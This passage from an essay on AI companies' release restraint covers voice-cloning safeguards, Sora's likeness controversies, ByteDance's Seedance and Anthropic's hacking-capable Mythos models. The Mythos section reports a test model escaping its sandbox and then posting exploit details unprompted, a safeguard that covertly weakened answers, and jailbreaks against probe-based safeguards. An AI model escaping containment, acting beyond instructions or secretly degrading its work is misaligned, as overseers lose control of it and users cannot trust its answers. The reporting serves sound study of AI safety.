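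xAI, the maker of Grok, joined them around the start of May 2026. Its version of Custom Voices copies a voice from about a minute of speech, and customers can make 30 voices free of charge. There is no individual approval for people who use its website, although xAI reserves automated creation through its API for business customers on its top plan. The user first reads out a passphrase, which the system checks in real time, and the system then compares that voice with the sample. xAI maintains that this makes it impossible to clone someone else or use an existing recording, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech*.

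xAI has shown that a company can open voice cloning to ordinary customers and keep a speaker check. The check does not make unauthorized cloning impossible, since a fraudster might play a clone made elsewhere into the microphone. OpenAI has a similar check but also vets its customers. Documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026) in June shows that xAI offered the feature only in the United States and excluded Illinois, probably because of the state's biometric privacy law, which also covers voiceprints.

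### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, checked these safeguards by trying to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

When Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked its researchers only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Descript required them to record themselves reading a consent statement, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports found this easy to get around. Resemble AI also did somewhat better than the first four, but its protection was incomplete. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, five of the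 six products had "easily bypassable safeguards".

Opening an account was no harder. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a name and an email address. A ticked box may help a company in court, but it cannot stop someone who is willing to lie, and a false name makes that person harder to find. Consumer Reports called on companies to verify the speaker's consent by technical means and argued that products with so few safeguards might already break consumer protection law.

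The test is good evidence that anyone could clone a stranger's voice in early 2025. But it covered only six products, and its results may not hold for them in late 2026, because companies can change a sign-up page in a day. It also did not measure how often people used the products for fraud. BGR cited reports that AI voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, but a scam can grow quickly while few people lose money to it.

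### What did OpenAI's restraint prevent?

Withholding Voice Engine probably did little to stop professional fraudsters. Anyone could already buy voice cloning when OpenAI announced it, whereas GPT-2 had no public equivalent when OpenAI first withheld it. In 2024, a criminal could get a voice clone with an email address and a false declaration. By the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI later used to defend gpt-oss, releasing Voice Engine would have added almost nothing to what such a person could do.

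The best reply is that a product's reach matters as well as its abilities. BGR argued that ordinary people would abuse an easy, cheap cloning tool from OpenAI, and pointed to the deepfakes that ChatGPT users made after the company loosened its image rules in March 2025. Someone who would never search for a specialist cloning service might copy a friend's or ex-partner's voice if ChatGPT had a button for it. If the button reached 100 million people and one in 100,000 used it to cheat somebody they would otherwise have left alone, there would be 1,000 new fraudsters, even though the technology had been on sale for years.

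Nobody has measured that fraction. The reply is also a better argument for keeping cloning out of ChatGPT than for keeping it from developers, who have to write software to use the API and could easily have found a rival service. OpenAI's choices since 2024 roughly match this distinction, with wider access for businesses and only preset voices for ChatGPT users.

Vetting developers may have become more useful as OpenAI's voice products improved. In 2024 one of its partners, the education company Age of Learning, was combining Voice Engine with GPT-4 to give pupils personalised replies in real time. GPT-Live can also listen while it speaks, and on 2 November 2026 OpenAI let every organisation that uses its API connect it to a phone line and place calls. If those organisations could also clone any voice they had on file, any one of them could hold conversations with thousands of parents at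 once, speaking to each in the voice of their own son or daughter. xAI's cloned voices also work in live conversation, so xAI could supply the technology for such calls too, but both companies' speaker checks are an obstacle.

The restraint also harmed people with good reasons to clone a voice, including patients who are losing their own. A few got access through the hospital trial. Others could go to ElevenLabs or another seller, which limited both the harm OpenAI did by refusing them and the protection its restraint provided.

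OpenAI did not open voice cloning to everyone even though rivals were selling it, and those rivals kept selling it after the robocalls that imitated Biden's voice. OpenAI could wait partly because few people choose a chatbot for its ability to clone the voices of people they know. Businesses that wanted a branded voice were a more valuable market, and OpenAI relaxed the limit for them first.

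## Video generation, 2024–2026

OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024. It kept Sora from the public for 298 days, until 9 December, and then let only a small group make videos from photographs of real people. Its rules for the next model, Sora 2, allowed living people to appear only if they had agreed. Complaints about Sora 2 in October 2025, and a similar episode at the Chinese company ByteDance four months later, help to test the common suspicion that AI companies release a product first and add limits only when someone recognisable objects.

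### Ten months between preview and release

Like Google's Imagen, Sora starts from noise, but it works on many frames at once. This helps it keep a person's appearance consistent even when they briefly leave the shot. The first version could make clips up to a minute long.

OpenAI's *Sora* announcement gave no release date but listed safety steps the company would take first. Outside specialists would try to make the model produce misleading or hateful videos. OpenAI would build a tool to recognise Sora's output, and its filters would reject requests for sexual content, extreme violence or celebrity likenesses. It also planned to attach C2PA metadata, a standard digital record of where a file came from.

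In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Sora was still "much, much more expensive" than the image generator DALL-E. She also promised that OpenAI would release nothing it was not confident about "when it comes to how it might affect global elections" (Hetzner 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). That spring OpenAI said "conversations with policymakers" were keeping Sora in research (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Sora video AI is stuck in research limbo*). In the autumn another executive, Kevin Weil, said the company still needed to improve the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and find enough computing power (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO*).

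Sora's release fits both explanations for the delay, safety and cost. It came 34 days after the American election of 5 November, as one would expect if OpenAI was worried about election fakes. But the model OpenAI released, Sora Turbo, was much faster than the February version and made clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI wrote in *Sora is here* (2024) that it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone.

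Outsiders tested the product and its safeguards from September into December, so OpenAI could hardly have finished its safety work much sooner. But it might have started those tests earlier if it had had a model cheap enough to sell. Cost may therefore explain much of the wait until September, and testing and the election may explain most of the remaining delay.

### What the testers found

OpenAI took most of the steps it had promised. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), testers in nine countries ran more than 15,000 generations. They found that setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world weakened the filters against sexual content. They also used the most worrying video they could get as the starting point for one that Sora would not have made from a single request. OpenAI then tightened its filters on uploads and finished videos.

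OpenAI reported that its first round of checks stopped 97.25% of about 200 forbidden requests for nudity and suggestive content. Checking the finished videos as well raised that to 97.59%, a difference of about one video. Its filter for deceptive election content caught 98% of what it should have in a test of about 500 artificial prompts.

These are good scores, but they cover only the kinds of request OpenAI had thought to test. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, complained in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora is here* that the testing had focused more on forbidden content than on videos that mislead through their style, such as shaky handheld footage that looks like an eyewitness's. OpenAI accepted that filters could not solve this problem, giving the example of a protest scene that might be part of a film or might be posted as real news.

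Labels on the videos could help with such cases, but before Sora went on sale, OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without the visible watermark. OpenAI made this change because some early users had found that the watermark got in the way of their work. More than 300 artists and others had taken part in early access, making over 500,000 requests. The metadata remained, but ordinary viewers do not see it, and people can strip it from a file.

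### Rivals during the wait

When OpenAI previewed Sora without releasing it, companies including Runway, Pika Labs and Stability AI had already launched or demonstrated video generators, according to Synthedia's *OpenAI's Sora Text-to-Video Demonstrations are Insanely Good*. Sora's videos were more realistic, but that advantage did not last long. The Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling in June 2024 and opened it worldwide in July. Runway opened its much improved Gen-3 Alpha to customers that summer. Google was more cautious with Veo, which it announced in May 2024 and offered first to selected creators, then to some business customers in December.

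OpenAI released Sora about five months after Kling became available worldwide. Competition may have added to the pressure to release it in 2024, but OpenAI hurried far less than Google had after ChatGPT came out. One likely reason is that Sora was expensive to run, so losing customers to a rival mattered less.

### Photographs of real people

At launch, OpenAI offered Sora to adults who subscribed to ChatGPT Plus or Pro, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The strictest limit was on uploading a picture or video of a real person for Sora to animate. AP's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only a small set of invited testers could do this, and that even they could not upload pictures of children. Artists had told OpenAI that they valued the feature, but the company wanted to see how a few people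 used it before opening it to more people.

It is unclear who gained access over the next nine months. In an OpenAI forum thread called *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, one user wrote that Pro subscribers could upload pictures of people, while another had read that a Pro account made no difference.

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it barred all video uploads and any image uploads that showed a photorealistic person, but let users put themselves into videos through a fecalled "cameo", later renamed "characters". A user first recorded a short video with sound, following instructions meant to prevent impersonation. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the user then decided who else could use the likeness, could see every video containing it, including other people's drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time.

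The recording captured the user's voice as well as their face. OpenAI therefore let ordinary people synthesize their own voices, within one app, 76 days before it let more business customers clone voices through its API.

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI let users animate photographs of family and friends without the recording if they declared that the people pictured had consented, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The change may have come somewhat earlier, because an undated post by AI Engineering, *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, described it as starting that week for "eligible users".

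The declaration was a much weaker check than the cameo process, which required the depicted person to take part. A user could now animate a photograph of an ex-partner by making a false declaration. To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter filters than it used for characters and put a watermark on every shared video. It had similarly allowed face uploads in DALL-E 2 while adding safeguards, but after only 90 days.

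### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

At the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI promised to block videos of public figures who had not opted in, but the app produced videos of many dead public figures, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from the police and acting out racist stereotypes. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her videos of him.

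On 16 October 2025, 16 days after the Sora app launched, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that the app would no longer make videos of King. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) described OpenAI's approach to setting limits as "shoot-first, aim-later". OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. CP24's *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) reported that estates and other authorised representatives could ask OpenAI to block a likeness.

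The policy was therefore opt-out for dead people and opt-in for the living. As with still images of politicians, an opt-out leaves room for satire, and it also allows videos of historical figures who have no estate to give permission. But it leaves the people affected to find videos and object to them, and a grieving family may first hear of a video when a stranger sends it to them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told NPR (2025) that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

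The case of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, was different because he was alive and had not opted in. Users generated his face and voice anyway, and he alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The statement describes opt-in as the policy from the start, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) listed the consent rule on launch day. OpenAI had therefore failed to enforce an existing rule for living actors, although some press accounts, including one in Tom's Guide, reported a switch from opt-out to opt-in.

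The system card also helps explain why OpenAI might have missed the problem. It reported that the safeguards blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used a person's likeness, and it gave scores for violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion. But it gave no score for the failure Cranston reported, which was that Sora 2 showed recognisable people without their consent in otherwise harmless videos.

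### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, one day after describing its looser rule on photographs. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Safety seems to have played little or no part in OpenAI's decision to shut down Sora. OpenAI said it needed to focus as demand for computing grew, and that the team would work on simulating the world for robots, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that making users' videos cost $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Field (2026) reported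 in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that industry sources told The Verge that Sora lagged behind competing models.

OpenAI was making it easier to animate people's photographs the same week it was shutting Sora down, so it probably didn't close the app because of deepfakes. The protests over deepfakes, which AP (2026) recalled in its report on the closure, may still have made the app less attractive to keep.

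| Limit on Sora | Began | First relaxation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model at all | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| Uploading pictures of real people | 9 December 2024 | By 23 March 2026, apart from test groups | At most 469 |
| Showing living public figures without their agreement | 9 December 2024 | None known before the app closed | 503, to closure |
| Showing Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 October 2025 | None known before the app closed | 192, to closure |

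The last two figures are minimums, because the product ended before OpenAI lifted the limits. For 13 of the 16 months that OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures, it allowed ChatGPT's image generator to draw many of the same people, so it was more worried about moving, talking fakes than about still ones.

### ByteDance's Seedance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026 (Team Seedance, 2026, *Seedance 2.0*). Users could upload a reference photograph, and the model would generate a video with matching sound. When Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a picture of his face, the model produced a voice almost identical to his, although he had supplied no recording.

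On 9 February, ByteDance's Jimeng app stopped accepting realistic photographs or videos of people as references (TechNode, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026). Jimeng and ByteDance's Doubao app also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar, much as OpenAI did for cameos. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) said that Seedance 2.0 had gone viral only a day before the block, and that the block looked like an attempt to head off trouble. ByteDance referred only to user feedback and a "healthy and sustainable creative environment".

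Pan appears in many public videos, so the model may have learned his face and voice together from its training data. This is a simpler explanation of his result than the model working out a voice from the shape of a face. ByteDance has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot check. If this explanation is right, the model would have been much worse at guessing a private person's voice, but it could still have put that person's face into a fake video.

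The block on photographs did not stop users from requesting celebrities. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* that Hollywood groups had accused ByteDance of using actors' likenesses without permission. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent legal demands over their characters. By 16 February ByteDance had promised safeguards for both likenesses and characters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). A month later it paused the model's global release. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) attributed the pause to copyright, so it does not count as restraint on safety grounds.

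The limit on faces outlasted the pause: ByteDance still blocked input images containing real faces when it added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the block and also reports that the model ranked in the top two on two public rankings. Evidently, a leading product could do without accepting real faces, at least for a while. If ByteDance has kept the block since, it had lasted 300 days by 6 December 2026.

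### Who has to complain

Sora 2's treatment of the dead closely fits the suspicion that developers release first and restrict later. Rosenberg made that accusation in the title of a law review post, *Forgiveness Before Permission*. xAI also restricted Grok's photo editing only after a scandal.

Some cases fit less well with the pattern of releasing a model first and restricting it after victims complain. OpenAI withheld the first Sora for ten months and restricted photographs of people before anyone could have complained about them. In Cranston's case, it repaired an existing limit. ByteDance released its model first, but the complaint that seems to have prompted its block came from a reviewer who had tested the model on himself, not from a victim.

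OpenAI defended releasing Sora early, writing in December 2024 that it was doing so to give society time to explore the technology and develop norms for its use. Developers do learn things from millions of users that a few dozen testers would miss. But it was predictable without millions of users that people would make insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI had been blocking the likenesses of public figures in its image generators as early as 2022.

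Complaints from influential people got quick results. King's estate and Cranston's union each got a public commitment from OpenAI within three weeks of the launch, and the studios got a promise from ByteDance within about two. All of them had lawyers and could attract press coverage. The limits they won mostly protected people like themselves, covering one historical figure, other dead people whose representatives ask, and performers. ByteDance's block on photographs was cruder and took a useful feature away from everyone, but it also protected people who would never have found out that somebody had put them in a video.

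## Claude Mythos and hacking ability, 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 because it was concerned that the model was too good at breaking into software. Nobody had yet complained of harm from the model, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s family had about Sora. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for 63 days, then released Claude Fable 5 with the hacking ability blocked. In June the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, and customers could not use it for 19 days. On 6 December, 243 days after the April announcement, Anthropic still reserved the hacking ability for approved organisations.

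### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both. In a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

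Developers had already fixed those two. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime. Outsiders therefore could not verify most of the "thousands" in April.

According to the model's system card, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the 1,507 known flaws in CyberGym, a test based on real software, at the first attempt from a short description. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, reproduced 67%. The difference was much greater for exploits. When Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal version of that test, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in about 71% of attempts.

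Almost every success in the Firefox test relied on the same two flaws, and Anthropic had removed some of the defences that protect a real user's browser. In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but no defenders were trying to stop it. It failed a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, meaning a computer set up to isolate a program.

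However, those testers had an early snapshot of the model. By June the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seen Mythos Preview complete the institute's industrial simulation in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. The system card therefore probably understated what the finished model could do.

Anthropic also described the danger of the model acting recklessly for an honest customer. Vetting customers protects against criminals but does not prevent this. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape its sandbox and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In the system card for a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate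 of the catastrophic risk posed by such behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in hacking tests.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the update list on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

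Important software already contains many undiscovered flaws, which often survived for years because few people had the skill to find them. A model with that skill makes them easy to find for anyone who can use it. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, so withholding its own could only delay attackers' access to this ability. The case for restricting access was that defenders could use the delay to find and fix the worst flaws, leaving fewer for attackers who later got a comparable model. In 2024, OpenAI had suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure a similar head start.

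This argument depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than the ability spreads. Anthropic wrote that the defensive work might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. A head start of two months, or even eight, can protect the most important systems but is too short to complete the defensive work. It also helps organisations outside the programme less, although they benefit when a partner fixes software they use.

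Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company could set its own terms for ending it. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. Its condition for release was clearer than those OpenAI had set for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

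### Releasing the model without the hacking

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A simple detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When the system blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that such switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

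The safeguards introduced with the June release also cover most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Hacking had been the main reason for the April restriction, which the June release ended, but Anthropic now also worried that well-resourced attackers could use the model for dangerous biological research. Without special training, Mythos-class models had beaten specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

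Because Fable 5 hands hacking tasks to Opus 4.8, the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is roughly the ability that Anthropic kept from the public. Anthropic published these results with the safeguards off for both Mythos models:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Finding a crash or worse without clues | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
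| Full working exploit in Firefox | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Average steps towards a full exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |

The public could already use a model nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, so Anthropic was mostly withholding the ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

### How well the block held

Anthropic tested the block with an automated attacker that could run the model for up to 400 turns per task and rewind or restart the conversation whenever the safeguards stopped it. The attacker got Opus 4.7, with its ordinary safeguards, to complete 73% of a set of simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. The improvement in safeguards between these models is the best evidence that Anthropic met the condition it had set in April.

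Human testing was less conclusive than Anthropic's launch post suggested. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of attempts in a public contest had produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks most hacking tasks at once. According to the system card, those contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. In a smaller private contest on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded, but contestants could not automate their attacks through the API.

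The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, and about two days later they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still trying to get it to complete a long attack when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That would stop most criminals but perhaps not a patient government, so Anthropic also relied on detecting attacks in progress. It began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for misuse. The company wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards were too broad. It might have learned more by waiting for the institute to finish.

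### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic apologised for a different safeguard the day after the release. Fable 5 restricted help with building the most advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, but did not tell the user. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective rather than switch to another model, using methods such as rewriting the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

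Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic would underhandedly reduce researchers' access. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Anthropic told Fortune it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and it made the limits visible. By 11 June the system card described a visible switch to an Opus model.

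This fixed the deception but left the restriction in place. A customer who gets a deliberately poor answer may waste weeks on it and cannot trust the good answers either, so the deception was a serious problem even if it affected only a small share of traffic. Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while hindering others, which Jeremy Howard of fast.ai argued would both advance the technology and concentrate power. Holding others back reduces the danger only if Anthropic is more careful than they are, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

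### The export-control order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available to the public, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

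The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. It later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The Next Web also pointed to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had published on X on 10 June.

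Anthropic complied but objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

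Later tests supported Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If a weak model can do the same thing, the jailbreak did not release the ability Anthropic was withholding. OpenAI made the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, but it is more convincing here. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have been less worried about those flaws than about what the next jailbreak would make possible.

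Part of the disagreement arose because Anthropic had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic believed that Amazon's technique had reached only this safety margin, but to an outsider, a breach of the margin looks much like a breach of the block itself. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners then began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft considers how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it.

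The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

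Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two sides had already clashed in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks.

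Anthropic opposed the suspension, so it does not count as restraint by the company. The order shows that a government can tighten a limit faster than a developer would, and it gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep the hacking block strict afterwards.

### One model, two durations

Anthropic has continued to release its strongest models in pairs. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it had vetted. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

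| What Anthropic withheld | Announced | General availability | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 |
| Its full hacking ability | 7 April 2026 | Not reached by 6 December 2026 | 243 so far |
| Its full ability in biology and chemistry | 9 June 2026 | Not reached by 6 December 2026 | 180 so far |

People who wanted a better model for writing software or analysing documents could use one from June, except during the suspension, because Fable 5 performed much like Mythos 5 when the safeguards did not intervene. Most people still could not use the model to develop attacks.

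Anthropic has relaxed the hacking limit so that many more defenders may use the ability, but each organisation still needs approval. It first added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, before the June release according to the company's update list. On 6 October, 182 days after the first announcement, it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security teams could apply.

Anthropic was also withholding much more hacking ability in November than in April. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete, multi-step attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76%. If Anthropic keeps improving its models, rivals could match all of Mythos Preview's abilities and still not offer what Anthropic is withholding by then.

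### How soon rivals caught up

By June OpenAI had a public model, GPT-5.5, that some people thought was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute found that the two performed at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

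Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) why other comparisons favoured Anthropic. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and estimated that the finished Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Within about two months of the announcement, a public rival had therefore roughly matched the early version, but not the version Anthropic gave its partners.

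While Anthropic was withholding its whole model, OpenAI let the public use GPT-5.5 and limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to vetted users. Anthropic adopted a similar division in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. That delay, like Fable 5's suspension, is weak evidence of how long a company would hold back by choice.

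By autumn, OpenAI's models were probably better at hacking than April's Mythos Preview. OpenAI had rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking by 1 September, and its GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, about the same as Mythos 5.1. The comparison of scores is rough because the two companies' models were tested on different tasks.

Anthropic kept its block on hacking anyway. But an ordinary customer who wants help with an attack can't just switch to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI vets its users too, so competition has put little pressure on this limit. A capable open-weight model would test it more, since anyone could remove the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. At that lag, the best open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or later if Mythos Preview was as far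 ahead of the trend as Epoch AI estimated.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Critics who suspected a marketing motive had some good evidence. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. This fairly challenges Anthropic's examples, but recognising a known flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program.

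Other organisations had more success. Across 21 of them, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above its 2025 level. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and Epoch AI pointed out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The thousands of flaws, the most striking part of Anthropic's announcement, are therefore weak evidence that the model was much better at finding them than earlier models.

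The evidence on exploits is much stronger. It includes tests that Anthropic did not design, and Epoch AI concluded that the ability was not just hype. If everyone had this ability, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. The independent developer Willison (2026) had reached a similar view on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

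Fable 5's launch also helps test the theory that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked computing power. Anthropic did expect a shortage in June. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, so serving the earlier model to everyone might well have been harder. But Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview by price in April too, and a shortage does not explain why it allowed its partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

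## Written commitments to pause release or training, 2023–2026

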